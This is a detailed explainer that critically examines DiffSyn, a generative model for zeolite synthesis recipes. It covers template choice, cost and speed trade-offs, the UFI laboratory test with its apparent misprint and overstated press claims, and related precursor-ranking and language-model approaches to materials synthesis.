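Template A binds CHA more strongly than template B does, but it binds AEI even more strongly, so it could easily produce AEI instead. B is the safer choice for making pure CHA.

This kind of comparison needs results for many frameworks and many molecules. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues ran more than 586,000 zeolite–molecule simulations for a 2021 paper in Science, *A priori control of zeolite phase competition and intergrowth with high-throughput simulations*. Chemists can look up binding results and earlier literature in Schwalbe-Koda's public database, *OSDB*, which covers 209 zeolites and 1,194 templates. It holds 112,426 simulated combinations, at most 45% of the possible pairs.

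Xie, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues, in *A comprehensive mapping of zeolite–template chemical space* (2025), replaced most of the simulations with machine learning. They trained models on hundreds of thousands of data points and listed 2.3 million molecules that chemists could plausibly make from commercially available ingredients. They then used the models to screen nearly 500 million zeolite–molecule pairs, or about 217 frameworks per molecule. The team confirmed two new templates in the laboratory, and both produced zeolites with new compositions. They released about 400 million of the predicted binding affinities, so a chemist can search them without running any simulations.

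Binding energy is a useful but imperfect filter. Li and colleagues report that a standard score based on it had an average AUC of 68.3% at predicting which templates suit a framework. An AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen suitable template above a randomly chosen unsuitable one, so guessing would get 50%. A newer formula by Hoffman, who also worked on DiffSyn, and colleagues raised the average to 71.8%, which still puts more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Tang, Altundal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational insights on the role of structure-directing agents*, also call it a complex challenge to predict which zeolite a given template will produce.

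Mistakes at this stage matter because DiffSyn can't reject a template. It turns noise into recipes for any pair of zeolite and template it receives, even if the template won't make that zeolite. A chemist who enters a poor template will still get a full batch of recipes, which may look reasonable.

Pan and colleagues took the templates for UFI, the zeolite they made in the laboratory, from a separate method. *Data-Driven SDA Design and High-Throughput Experimentation* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) combines many simulations with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The method helps chemists choose inorganic ions as well as organic molecules. Some other zeolites, including FAU and LTA, can form without a template, which removes this step and probably most of the cost.

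### Running the model

Once the chemist has a framework and a template, DiffSyn can generate 1,000 recipes in less than a minute. Pan described the result to Winn as "a very good initial guess".

The code for preparing the data and for training and evaluating the models is public in the GitHub repository eltonpan/zeosyn_gen, and version 1.0.1 is archived on Zenodo. The ZeoSyn recipes are on figshare. *DiffSyn* doesn't say whether the release includes a trained model, so a new user may have to train one first. Training took the team about two days on one graphics card.

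The user must also supply the framework's geometric measurements and, for a template that isn't in ZeoSyn, calculate the molecule's fourteen descriptors. Pan and colleagues began that calculation with RDKit, a free chemistry program.

### From ratios to ingredients

DiffSyn's gel numbers give amounts of elements, ions and molecules, so the chemist has to work out which chemicals to weigh. Suppose a recipe calls for 0.3 sodium ions, 0.4 hydroxide ions and 0.2 template molecules per silicon atom. If the template comes as its hydroxide, it supplies 0.2 of the hydroxide ions. Adding 0.2 of sodium hydroxide supplies the other 0.2, along with 0.2 of the sodium ions. The last 0.1 of sodium has to come from something that adds no hydroxide, such as sodium chloride (table salt). That is probably why sodium chloride is on the team's price list even though chloride isn't one of DiffSyn's twelve numbers.

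Some recipes are harder to convert. If the same gel needed only 0.1 hydroxide, the template alone would add too much. The chemist could buy half of the template as a bromide, but that would add bromide ions, which aren't in the recipe.

Water can cause a similar problem. The silica suspension the team used for UFI is 60% water by weight, so it adds about 5 water molecules for every silicon atom. A gel with only 3, like the fluoride synthesis of CHA described earlier, would need a drier silica source or a drying step. A chemist can rule out a few suggestions this way before ranking the rest.

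### The price of a gel

The supplement to *DiffSyn* gives a cost figure for each ingredient, taken from an earlier paper on designing templates. The table applies these figures to an invented CHA gel that contains the sodium, hydroxide and template from the first example.

| Ingredient | Amount per silicon | Cost figure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloidal silica | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Aluminium hydroxide | 0.07 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
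| Sodium hydroxide | 0.2 | 0.0087 | 0.002 |
| Sodium chloride | 0.1 | 0.0069 | 0.001 |
| Template | 0.2 | 190 | 38 |

The template makes up 99.9% of the total cost. Even at a thousandth of its current price, it would account for nearly half. Ranking these recipes by cost is therefore almost the same as ranking them by how much template they use.

The calculation assumes the figures are prices per mole. The supplement doesn't give a unit, although the chart of CHA recipes shows costs in dollars. If the figures were per gram, the template's share would be even larger, because a mole of it weighs more than a mole of any other listed ingredient, even counting the water in the silica suspension.

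The printed formula also seems incomplete, because it adds up the cost figures without multiplying them by the amounts. As written, it would give every gel with these five ingredients a cost of 190.10, so the gels couldn't be ranked by cost. The costs on the chart do vary, so the team must have included the amounts.

### Cheap or fast

The cheapest recipe usually isn't the fastest, so ranking recipes on both price and speed involves a trade-off. A recipe is Pareto-optimal if no other recipe in the batch beats it on one measure without being worse on the other, and all such recipes form the Pareto front. The next table applies the supplement's template price to four invented recipes.

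| Recipe | Template per silicon | Cost | Crystallization time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 9.5 | 240 hours |
| B | 0.10 | 19 | 120 hours |
| C | 0.15 | 28.5 | 144 hours |
| D | 0.30 | 57 | 48 hours |

The chemist can rule out recipe C because B is both cheaper and faster. The other three are Pareto-optimal, and the choice among them depends on the user. A manufacturer might prefer A, while a researcher who needs a small sample this week would probably pay for D.

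Pan and colleagues did this with DiffSyn's suggestions for CHA with TMAda. This is how the recipes change along the front.

| | Cheapest recipes | Fastest recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Template per silicon | lower | higher |
| Aluminium per silicon | about the same | about the same |
| Sodium hydroxide per silicon | about the same, or lower | about the same, or higher |
| Crystallization temperature | around 140 °C | around 160 °C |

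The entry for sodium hydroxide is vague because the paper first reports that the amount stays fairly constant along the front, then reports that raising it, together with the template and the temperature, would favour a faster reaction. Both could be true if the increase in sodium hydroxide is small compared with the change in template.

Cheaper recipes use less template, which follows almost automatically from the prices. It is more useful to know which low-template recipes the model proposes as plausible, and what else changes in them. Pan and colleagues comment that the templates that make CHA faster tend to be more expensive. Every recipe here uses the same template, so they presumably mean that the faster recipes use more of it.

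The change in temperature is harder to interpret. With the activation energy assumed earlier, 80 kilojoules per mole, going from 140 to 160 °C would by itself cut the crystallization time to about a third. The cost calculation leaves out the cost of heating, so one might expect the cheap recipes to be as hot as the fast ones. Perhaps low-template gels produce something other than CHA at 160 °C, or perhaps chemists have mostly tried them at lower temperatures. Heating one of the cheap gels to 160 °C would be an easy test, and if it produced CHA, the recipe might be both cheap and fast.

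### How far to trust the ranking

Some of the recipes on the model's Pareto front are cheaper and faster than the 20 cheapest published recipes on the same chart. However, the published recipes are known to make CHA, while *DiffSyn* reports no laboratory test of the CHA suggestions. The comparison also leaves out fast published recipes that are not among the 20 cheapest. Comparing the model's front with the Pareto front for all published recipes would be fairer.

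The bigger problem is that the model supplies the crystallization times, and its batch averages for time are off by a mean of 152 hours. If a chemist stops after the 24 hours a recipe specifies, the gel may not have finished crystallizing.

Searching for the fastest recipe makes this worse, because it favours recipes whose generated times are too short by mistake. Suppose every gel in a batch of 1,000 needs 120 hours, and the generated times scatter around that value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 hours. The shortest time, which is the model's largest underestimate, would typically be about 23 hours. A chemist who picked that recipe would take the vessel out of the oven almost 100 hours early.

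Published times can also be too long, because they may include unnecessary days in the oven. Recipes that use those times would look slow in the ranking even if they are among the best.

A chemist could partly fix this by judging each recipe by the typical time of the generated recipes most similar to it, rather than by its own time alone. That would reduce the influence of flukes, but not of habits shared across the literature. An experiment would be more reliable. The chemist could fill several small vessels with the same gel, heat them together and open one each day to see when the crystals have finished growing.

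A chemist could also run the shortlist through Pan and colleagues' 2024 classifier and discard recipes that it predicts will fail or produce a different zeolite. But the classifier was trained on the same collection of recipes as DiffSyn, so the two models may share some mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the chemist still has to decide

"The scientist can pick whichever synthesis path they want," Pan told Winn. Cost and time are only two of the possible reasons for picking one. The cost figures cover the ingredients in the gel, but a manufacturer cares about the cost per kilogram of usable zeolite, which also depends on the yield, and DiffSyn doesn't predict that. A cheap gel that turns only half its silica into crystals may cost more per kilogram of zeolite than a gel that is 50% more expensive but turns nearly all of its silica into crystals.

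It doesn't predict the quality of the crystals either. Two recipes can both make CHA but give crystals with different Si/Al ratios, and so different numbers of charged sites. The arrangement of the aluminium can also matter. For the CHA example, *DiffSyn* cites a 2016 paper by Di Iorio and Gounder on using mixtures of organic and inorganic ions to control whether aluminium atoms in the framework are isolated or paired. Replacing some of the expensive template with cheap sodium could therefore change how the zeolite performs as a catalyst, even if its framework is right.

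The chemist also has to choose everything the twelve numbers don't cover, from the silica source to the seed crystals. The chemist may depart from the model's most frequent suggestions because of what they know about competing phases. For UFI, an expert chose a temperature that DiffSyn suggested only occasionally, partly to avoid making LTA.

A shortlist is also more useful if its recipes differ from one another. The top-ranked recipes are often near-copies, like the six EMT recipes that Olanrewaju and colleagues tested, and if one fails, the rest may well fail for the same reason. A chemist with six vessels might do better to test two of the cheapest recipes on the front, two of the fastest, and two from the part of the batch where DiffSyn's suggestions are most concentrated. The last two may be neither cheap nor fast, but they should be closest to what has worked before, so if they fail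 as well, the template would be one of the first things to question.

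## What did the laboratory test show?

Pan and colleagues made the zeolite UFI four times, using recipes within the range of DiffSyn's suggestions. This shows that some of those suggestions can work for a pairing of zeolite and template that wasn't in the model's data. The test is weaker evidence that the recipe came from the model. The chemists chose a temperature that DiffSyn suggested only occasionally and added two ingredients it can't suggest, and several of them also worked on a separate study that made UFI with the same template.

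### Why UFI?

UFI is a small-pore zeolite that might be useful for cleaning exhaust gas by selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia reacts with nitrogen oxides on metal atoms inside the zeolite to form nitrogen and water. Hot steam in the exhaust can remove aluminium from the framework until the crystal collapses. Zeolites with less aluminium usually last longer, so chemists want to make UFI with a high Si/Al ratio in the crystal.

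Chemists discovered the zeolite UFI with a method called charge density mismatch. They start with a mixture whose positive ions can't balance the negative charge of the aluminium, then add a second template to trigger crystallization. The method has worked only for zeolites with a fair amount of aluminium, with Si/Al ratios from 1 to about 10.

The template for the DiffSyn test was Kryptofix 222, a molecule in which three chains connect two nitrogen atoms and enclose a space large enough for a metal ion. Lee and colleagues used simulations to pick it from more than 2,000 candidates. They were looking for molecules that stabilize a large cage called lta (in lower case), which occurs in the frameworks UFI, LTA, RHO and KFI. They report making all four, using different inorganic ions to steer the gel towards each one.

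Using a template that suits four frameworks makes the test demanding, because the rest of the recipe has to produce the right one. DiffSyn's training data also didn't include the pairing of UFI with Kryptofix 222. But Pan and colleagues don't specify whether the data included UFI with other templates, or Kryptofix 222 with other frameworks. If both were included, the model only had to combine a framework and a template that had already appeared separately in its training data.

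### Four versions of one recipe

Soonhyoung Kwon, a co-author who finished a PhD at MIT in 2024, made and analysed the samples. Each gel contained a silica suspension, aluminium hydroxide, sodium hydroxide and two templates, Kryptofix 222 and the small positive ion tetramethylammonium (TMA). Kwon also added seed crystals of UFI. Kwon stirred the gel for a day at room temperature, then heated it at 175 °C for 168 hours in a rotating, Teflon-lined vessel. Finally, Kwon washed and dried the crystals and burned out the templates at 580 °C.

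The supplement to the *DiffSyn* preprint lists the four gels and the Si/Al ratio of the crystals from each.

| Sample | Si/Al in the gel | Sodium per silicon | Kryptofix 222 per silicon | Si/Al in the crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI-1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 14.0 |
| UFI-2 | about 15 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 19.0 |
| UFI-3 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 13.6 |
| UFI-4 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 13.0 |

All four gels had 15 water molecules and 0.05 TMA ions per silicon atom, and none contained potassium, germanium, boron or fluoride. The temperature, time, rotation and seeding were also the same for all four. The results are therefore closer to one success with small variations than to four independent successes.

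The recipe for UFI-2 differed from that for UFI-1 only in using about a third less aluminium. This raised the ratio in the crystal from 14.0 to 19.0, so the high ratio that the paper emphasizes came mainly from putting less aluminium into the gel. The recipe for UFI-4 differed from that for UFI-1 only in using a third less Kryptofix 222. It still produced UFI, so using less Kryptofix 222 could save money. The crystal ratio fell from 14.0 to 13.0, but with one sample of each, that could be ordinary variation between runs.

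### The printed recipe has a likely misprint

*DiffSyn* gives the recipe for UFI-2 both as a formula and as masses to weigh out, and the two should agree. The silica suspension is 40% silica by weight, so 6 grams contain 2.4 grams of silica, or 0.040 moles of silicon. The third column shows the moles of each other ingredient divided by the moles of silicon.

| Ingredient | Printed mass | Per silicon, from the mass | Per silicon, from the formula |
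|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydroxide (50% solution) | 0.64 g | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kryptofix 222 | 2.31 g | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TMA hydroxide (with 5 waters) | 0.36 g | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Water | 6.9 g, plus water in the other ingredients | 15.3 | 15 |
| Aluminium hydroxide | 0.021 g | 0.0067 | 0.066 |

The printed amounts match the formula except for the aluminium, which is ten times too low. The printed mass would give a gel with a Si/Al ratio of about 148, while the formula gives about 15. The correct mass is almost certainly 0.21 grams, misprinted as 0.021. The sample list in the supplement also gives a ratio near 15, and a gel with a ratio of 148 could produce crystals with a ratio of 19 only if at most about 13% of its silicon ended up in them.

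The error appears in both the preprint and the journal version. It doesn't affect the result, but a chemist who followed the printed masses would add a tenth of the intended aluminium and might conclude that the recipe doesn't work. Anyone who later added this recipe to a dataset would have to redo the arithmetic to catch the mistake, because checking the entry against the article wouldn't reveal it.

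In all four samples, the crystals also have a higher Si/Al ratio than the gel. Chemists usually see the opposite in alkaline gels, because some of the silicon stays dissolved. For UFI-1, even if all the silicon had ended up in the crystals, they would have contained only 71% of the gel's aluminium.

Impure aluminium hydroxide might explain the difference. The team bought it from a pharmaceutical supplier, and the kind used in medicines often contains extra water. If it held 20% less aluminium than its chemical formula implies, the real ratios in the gels would have been about 12.5 for three samples and 19 for UFI-2, close to the ratios in the crystals. Pan and colleagues don't discuss the difference, so this is only a guess, but measuring the aluminium in the starting material would settle it.

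### Is it really UFI?

The main evidence is X-ray diffraction. When X-rays hit a crystal, the regularly spaced layers of atoms scatter them strongly at certain angles. Bragg's law connects the angle to the spacing:

d = λ / (2 × sin θ)

Here d is the distance between layers, λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and θ is half the angle by which the beam changes direction. The team used X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres. If a peak appeared where the beam turns by 10°, the spacing between layers would be 0.154 / (2 × sin 5°), or about 0.88 nanometres. Each framework has its own set of spacings, so the full pattern of peaks can be used to identify it.

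All four samples gave X-ray diffraction patterns that closely match the one calculated for UFI. This is good evidence that UFI was the main crystalline product, since much LTA would have produced extra peaks. But diffraction can easily miss a small amount of another crystal, and it is even less sensitive to amorphous material, which has no regular layers and so produces no sharp peaks. *DiffSyn* reports neither yield nor crystallinity, so it's unclear how much of each gel became UFI.

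The missing yield matters a little more because the seeds were also UFI. The recipe calls for 4% seeds by weight. If that means 4% of the silica's weight, and nearly all the silica crystallized, the seeds would be a negligible part of the product. If only a fifth of the silica crystallized, they would make up about a sixth of the product. The seeds alone are unlikely to have produced strong UFI peaks in four samples, but knowing the yield would rule out that possibility.

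Kwon measured the Si/Al ratio by dissolving 10 milligrams of each sample in hydrofluoric acid, diluting the solution, and spraying it into a very hot plasma. Each element in the plasma gives off light at its own wavelengths, and comparing its brightness with that of solutions of known concentration shows how much of the element the sample contains.

Elemental analysis is a standard and accurate method, but it measures everything in the sample, not just the framework. Suppose 10% of the silicon in UFI-2 was in leftover amorphous silica with no aluminium. The framework's silicon-to-aluminium ratio would then be 17.1 instead of 19.0. If aluminium was stuck in the pores, the framework's ratio would instead be higher than 19.0. Solid-state nuclear magnetic resonance could distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only X-ray diffraction, elemental analysis and electron microscopy.

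Under the microscope, the crystals are thin plates leaning against one another, which the team calls a house-of-cards shape. Pan and colleagues write that this shape makes them highly promising as catalysts. Thin plates can help because molecules don't have to travel far to get in and out. But the team didn't run any catalytic reactions, and their published image shows UFI-1, not the sample with the record-level ratio.

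### Why sodium and not potassium?

For UFI, DiffSyn mostly suggested gels high in sodium and low in potassium. Pan and colleagues looked for a physical reason by calculating how strongly each ion binds to two of UFI's building units, called wbc and rth. They left out the third, the lta cage, because they assumed that the template directs its formation.

For each building unit, the researchers cut a small cluster of atoms out of the known crystal structure and capped the broken bonds. They replaced one or two silicon atoms with aluminium in the most stable arrangement, placed the ion in the middle and let it move to its preferred position while the other atoms stayed fixed. They then calculated the binding energy using density functional theory, a standard approximation for calculating the energies of electrons. As with templates, a more negative number means stronger binding.

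These are the results in *DiffSyn*, with water included approximately, in kilojoules per mole.

| Building unit | Sodium | Potassium | Advantage of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| wbc | −70 | −50 | 20 |
| rth | +13 | +63 | 50 |

Sodium does better than potassium in both units. However, the values for rth are positive for both ions, so according to the calculation, leaving the water and entering that unit is energetically unfavourable for both, though less so for sodium. The calculation therefore supports the claim that sodium suits UFI better than potassium, but not that sodium stabilizes both units.

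An energy difference can greatly affect how often each ion occupies a site. At 175 °C, an advantage of 20 kilojoules per mole corresponds to odds of about 200 to 1, if nothing else matters. But an error of the same size in the calculated difference would remove the preference. Such an error is a real possibility because the calculation treats water as a uniform medium, whereas small ions like sodium hold individual water molecules tightly.

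The calculation also leaves out the template, which might interact with the ions. Kryptofix 222 is best known for trapping potassium, which fits its central space better than sodium does. In a gel with potassium, much of the potassium could end up inside the template instead of in the building units. This might help or hinder the formation of UFI, but the calculation can't show which because it compares the ions in empty building units.

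DiffSyn may have favoured sodium simply because it is very common in zeolite recipes, rather than because of anything specific to UFI. The calculated energies show that the suggestion was reasonable, but not how the model arrived at it. The experiments don't settle the question either, because none of the four gels contained potassium. Repeating UFI-1 with potassium hydroxide in place of sodium hydroxide would have been a direct test.

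A broader test could include the other frameworks that Lee and colleagues made, since they got RHO, KFI, LTA and UFI from the same template by choosing different inorganic ions. Someone could use DiffSyn to generate recipes for all four with Kryptofix 222 and check whether the amounts of sodium and potassium change as they did in the successful syntheses. A model that generally suggests sodium, whatever the framework, would do badly. The test would only be partial, because Lee and colleagues also considered ions that aren't among DiffSyn's twelve numbers.

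### What the model chose and what the chemists chose

DiffSyn's main cluster of suggestions for UFI had temperatures between 100 and 150 °C, but the chemists picked 175 °C, where there was a smaller cluster. Pan and colleagues give two reasons: crystals grow faster in a hotter gel, and temperatures above 170 °C avoid LTA, the competing phase.

This choice probably mattered. With the activation energy assumed in the earlier examples, 80 kilojoules per mole, a synthesis that takes 7 days at 175 °C would take about 25 days at 150 °C and more than three months at 125 °C. If the chemists had used the main temperature range and still heated for a week, they might have taken out an unfinished gel, or one full of LTA. They didn't report trying this, so the cooler recipes might have worked.

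Pan and colleagues call the low temperatures unusual but don't explain them. One reason may be that chemists can't specify the crystal's Si/Al ratio in DiffSyn. The team wanted UFI with little aluminium, but the model could only propose recipes for UFI in general, and aluminium-rich zeolites often form at lower temperatures. The published recipes most similar to DiffSyn's suggestions fit this explanation. The supplement to the *DiffSyn* preprint lists ten frameworks for these recipes, including FAU and EMT, which tend to form at low temperatures.

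UFI isn't on that list. The team may have excluded it, or the data may have contained few or no UFI recipes. If the data did contain some and the team didn't exclude them, the model's suggestions for UFI don't look much like earlier UFI recipes. That would make the successful synthesis more impressive, because the model couldn't have produced its recipe by copying them.

The table shows where each part of the final recipe came from.

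| Part of the recipe | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Kryptofix 222 and TMA as the templates | the selection method of Lee and colleagues |
| Gel Si/Al, sodium, water, amount of template | DiffSyn's main cluster |
| No potassium, germanium, boron or fluoride | DiffSyn's main cluster |
| 168 hours of heating | DiffSyn's main cluster |
| 175 °C | the chemists, from a smaller cluster |
| Seed crystals, a day of stirring, rotation | the chemists |

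Pan and colleagues point out that nine of the ten numbers they compared, all but the temperature, were in the model's main cluster. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the nine are ingredients that the gel doesn't contain, and most zeolite chemists would have left out germanium, boron and fluoride without a model's help. A fifth is the heating time of one week, which is a very common choice. The other four are the amounts of aluminium, sodium, water and template. The comparison also omits hydroxide, one of DiffSyn's twelve numbers.

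Each of the nine numbers also matches on its own, but DiffSyn is meant to propose complete recipes. If the model usually paired this kind of gel with 125 °C, it may seldom have suggested the same gel at 175 °C. A chart in the paper reduces each recipe to two coordinates and shows the four experiments among the generated recipes. This is reassuring, but recipes that differ in important ways can appear close together on such a chart.

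### Seeds and a second template

The chemists' two additions could have mattered as much as anything the model suggested. Seed crystals give the dissolved silicon and aluminium a UFI surface to grow on, so UFI can start growing sooner than LTA. All four samples had seeds, so there was no unseeded sample for comparison. With seeds, UFI may form from gels that would otherwise produce something else, which would make the exact composition less important.

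The seeds also show that the laboratory already had UFI. Kwon used the hydrogen form, which chemists usually prepare from a finished zeolite by burning out the template and exchanging the ions. *DiffSyn* doesn't state who made those crystals or which recipe they used. If the seeds came from a gel very similar to these four, the experiment would mostly have confirmed a recipe the chemists already had.

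*Dual organic structure-directing agents in zeolite synthesis* (Javdani, Bae and colleagues, 2025) also reviews cases in which two templates together achieve what neither can achieve alone. TMA and Kryptofix 222 might work together in this way. UFI-1 contained only one TMA ion for every three molecules of Kryptofix 222, but a small amount could be enough if TMA helps with a part of the framework that the larger molecule can't reach. A DiffSyn query takes only one template, so the model generated its recipes without any information about TMA.

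The experiment tested a recipe that came partly from DiffSyn and partly from experienced chemists. Pan and colleagues fairly describe this as a synergy between the model and human expertise, and it is probably how most chemists would use the model. But it's hard to know how much the model contributed, because there's no result for the chemists working without it.

### How many attempts did it take?

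Pan and colleagues report four successful syntheses but not how many they attempted. Neither version of the paper mentions a failed run or states that there were none. Four successes would be much less encouraging out of forty attempts than out of four.

Even four successes out of four wouldn't establish a high success rate. If each recipe had an independent 50% chance of working, all four would work about 6% of the time. These four recipes were also so similar that they would probably have succeeded or failed together.

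The team could have attempted more syntheses than the four it reported. Kwon's *Enhancing Zeolite Synthesis with Tailored Structure-Directing Agents (SDAs) and High-throughput Platform*, an MIT doctoral thesis from February 2024, describes equipment for testing many synthesis conditions at once, so readers can't assume the number of attempts was small just because each synthesis took a week. The thesis doesn't show that the team ran dozens of gels and reported the best four.

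The four samples also give some reason to think that UFI isn't very sensitive to the gel's composition. The amount of Kryptofix 222 ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 per silicon atom, and every gel produced UFI. Finding out how wide the workable range is would require testing very different recipes, which the team left for future work.

A more convincing experiment could use the same equipment. The chemists could draw twenty recipes at random from DiffSyn's batch and follow them without adjusting the temperature. They could compare the results with those from twenty recipes written by a chemist who hadn't seen the model's suggestions, and from twenty published recipes for similar frameworks with Kryptofix 222 swapped in. They would have to treat every gel the same way, adding seeds to all of them or to none. If DiffSyn's recipes produced UFI more often than the others, the chemists could credit the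 model with the difference.

### Had the laboratory already made it?

Pan and colleagues write that the pairing of UFI with Kryptofix 222 wasn't in the training data, which is easy to accept because the articles in the dataset end in 2021. They also write that no one had previously reported the pairing. That claim is harder to assess, because they cite the study by Lee and colleagues as the source of their templates, and Lee and colleagues report making UFI after identifying Kryptofix 222 as the best template.

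The two studies also share seven authors, including Pan, Olivetti and Kwon. The dates don't show which work came first. The journal received the DiffSyn manuscript in April 2025, and the study by Lee and colleagues is dated 17 September 2025, the same month as the DiffSyn preprint. The claim that the pairing was unreported may have been true when the team submitted the paper, but it needed updating by the time the journal published it in February 2026.

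The laboratory's work on this family of zeolites predates DiffSyn's first workshop paper. Kwon had already reported in the 2024 thesis that a template that can produce several zeolites could be used to make particular ones. The work produced pure zeolites of the LTA family with the highest Si/Al ratios reported until then from hydroxide-based gels. These results closely resemble what Lee and colleagues later described, though the thesis abstract mentions neither UFI nor Kryptofix 222.

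DiffSyn's data contained nothing from the thesis or the study by Lee and colleagues, so the pairing was new to the model, but it probably wasn't new to the people choosing among the recipes. If Kwon already knew that UFI forms at 175 °C from a seeded sodium gel with TMA, the chemists may have searched the 1,000 suggestions for ones that matched. A recipe could then fall within the model's range and succeed without teaching them anything new.

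*DiffSyn* doesn't compare its four gels with those of Lee and colleagues or state whether the two studies used separate samples. A short account of what the team had made before running the model would answer most of these questions, as would the date of the first successful UFI synthesis with Kryptofix 222.

The calculated binding energies also look less like independent support in light of the study by Lee and colleagues. They used about 24,000 published synthesis conditions and density functional theory calculations to work out which ions favour which frameworks. The dataset behind DiffSyn has 23,961 recipes, so the two studies may have used the same ones. If so, they could easily agree about sodium because they learned from the same literature.

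### New, record-breaking and more stable?

The preprint, the journal paper and the MIT announcement describe the result differently.

| Claim | Preprint | Journal paper | MIT announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | new pairing of UFI and template | new pairing of UFI and template | a "new zeolite material" |
| Crystal Si/Al of 19.0 | highest recorded for UFI | one of the highest recorded for UFI | not mentioned |
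| Thermal stability | expected to improve | expected to improve | "showed improved thermal stability" |

The UFI framework was already known. It had a three-letter code and a published structure, which the team used to check its X-ray patterns. The material could still be new as a version of UFI with an unusually high Si/Al ratio. Winn doesn't name UFI or explain this in the article for MIT, so a reader could easily think DiffSyn had helped create a previously unknown zeolite.

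The *DiffSyn* preprint calls the Si/Al ratio of 19.0 the highest yet recorded in UFI synthesis, while the journal version more cautiously calls it one of the highest. The authors don't explain the change. They cite a 2016 ACS Catalysis paper on UFI by Jo and colleagues, with "high-silica" in its title, but they give no Si/Al ratio from it or from any other earlier UFI. Readers therefore can't tell whether 19.0 is far above the usual range or only slightly higher than what chemists had achieved ten years before. The ratio is nearly twice the upper limit of about 10 for charge density mismatch, but Jo and colleagues' paper would be the fairer comparison.

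Lee and colleagues also claim record ratios for all four of their zeolites, but only among syntheses that use hydroxide and no fluoride. If their UFI had a ratio above 19.0, the preprint's claim to the overall record was wrong or quickly out of date. If the ratio was exactly 19.0, the two studies may describe the same crystals.

The most serious difference between Winn's article and the paper is over thermal stability. The article says UFI-2 "showed" higher stability, but Pan and colleagues only expect this, citing earlier research on other zeolites with less aluminium. They didn't report a stability test. They heated all the samples at 580 °C in dry air for six hours, but this is a routine step to remove the templates, and exhaust catalysts have to survive steam.

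The improvement that Winn describes may still be real. Lee and colleagues report that their high-silica zeolites withstood hot steam better than conventional versions, which would support the claim if their UFI was similar to UFI-2. But that evidence comes from their study, not the DiffSyn paper. Chemists could test UFI-2 itself fairly simply by heating it in steam next to a UFI sample with more aluminium and comparing how much of each crystal is left.

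## How are other materials' syntheses planned, and could DiffSyn be extended to them?

Chemists make many ceramics and battery materials by grinding powders together and heating the mixture until it reacts, a method called solid-state synthesis. Like most inorganic materials, these don't crystallize from a gel around a template. For lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO₂), a common material in battery electrodes, one powder has to supply the lithium and another the cobalt. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (Prein, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists lithium carbonate and lithium hydroxide as valid lithium sources, each combined with the cobalt oxide Co₃O₄.

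The proportions of the starting compounds, or precursors, mostly follow from the target's formula. LiCoO₂ needs one lithium atom per cobalt atom, perhaps with a little extra lithium to replace what evaporates. Most of DiffSyn's ten gel numbers are therefore of little use for planning such materials. A planner has to choose the precursors, and then the order of the steps, the temperature, the time and the gas in the furnace.

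The choice of precursors is discrete, so it doesn't fit DiffSyn's method of adding noise to numbers and removing it again. Suppose we coded lithium carbonate as 1, lithium hydroxide as 2 and lithium nitrate as 3. These codes would place the hydroxide midway between the other two, although the chemicals have no such order. If the carbonate and the nitrate were both plausible choices, the model could average them and output 2, the code for the hydroxide, which might not work.

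### Ranking starting compounds

One alternative is to score possible precursors and rank combinations of them, as the model in *Retro-Rank-In* (Prein, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does. Thorben Prein, Elton Pan and Elsa Olivetti worked on both this model and DiffSyn.

Retro-Rank-In represents each compound by the fractions of the elements in it, so titanium dioxide (TiO₂) is one-third titanium and two-thirds oxygen. An encoder pretrained on more than two million compositions turns these fractions into a list of numbers. A second network, the ranker, takes the lists for a target and a possible precursor and estimates the probability that the precursor appears in a recipe for that target. The ranker's training data contains equal numbers of pairs that occur in published recipes and pairs that don't.

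To plan a synthesis, the model assigns a probability to every available precursor, assembles sets that supply all the necessary elements, and multiplies the probabilities within each set. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to lithium carbonate, 0.5 to lithium hydroxide, 0.9 to Co₃O₄, and 0.4 to CoO, another cobalt oxide. The four possible pairs would rank as follows.

| Precursors | Score |
|---|---|
| lithium carbonate and Co₃O₄ | 0.72 |
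| lithium hydroxide and Co₃O₄ | 0.45 |
| lithium carbonate and CoO | 0.32 |
| lithium hydroxide and CoO | 0.20 |

Earlier models could only suggest precursors from their training data, but Retro-Rank-In can score any compound with a known formula. For Cr₂AlB₂, a compound of chromium, aluminium and boron, the team gave it 15 possible precursors, all absent from its training data. It ranked the published combination, CrB and aluminium, third.

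Prein and colleagues tested the model on solid-state recipes that other researchers had extracted from the literature. More than half of the 18,804 usable entries were duplicates, so the team divided the data in three increasingly strict ways. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the published precursors exactly.

| How the team divided the data | Right on the first guess | Right within ten guesses | Best other model within ten guesses |
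|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates kept | 67% | 90% | 86% |
| Duplicates removed | 49% | 78% | 71% |
| No combination of elements in both training and test sets | 47% | 76% | 68% |

Removing the duplicates lowered the model's first-guess score by 18 percentage points, so some of the high scores in earlier work probably came from repeated recipes. Retro-Rank-In was slightly behind the best other model on the first guess in all three tests, but it produced a better list, which suits a chemist who can try several combinations.

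Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the precursors are independent. Suppose half the recipes for a material combine A with B and the other half combine C with D, where A and C supply one element and B and D supply the other. Each precursor gets a probability of 0.5, so the untried pair A and D scores 0.25, the same as the two pairs that work. Pan and colleagues raised the same problem with regression, which can pair a good temperature with the wrong time. It may matter less for precursors, because Prein and colleagues found that strongly correlated pairs are uncommon.

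A bigger limitation is that Retro-Rank-In doesn't predict temperature, time or pressure. The model and DiffSyn predict complementary parts of the recipe.

### Asking a language model

A general-purpose language model can propose both the precursors and the conditions, because its training text includes a lot of chemistry. Prein and colleagues gave seven language models 40 example recipes each and tested them on 1,000 reactions. GPT-4.1 predicted the published precursors on its first attempt 53.8% of the time and within five attempts 66.1% of the time. The best specialized model in the literature had reached 73% within five attempts.

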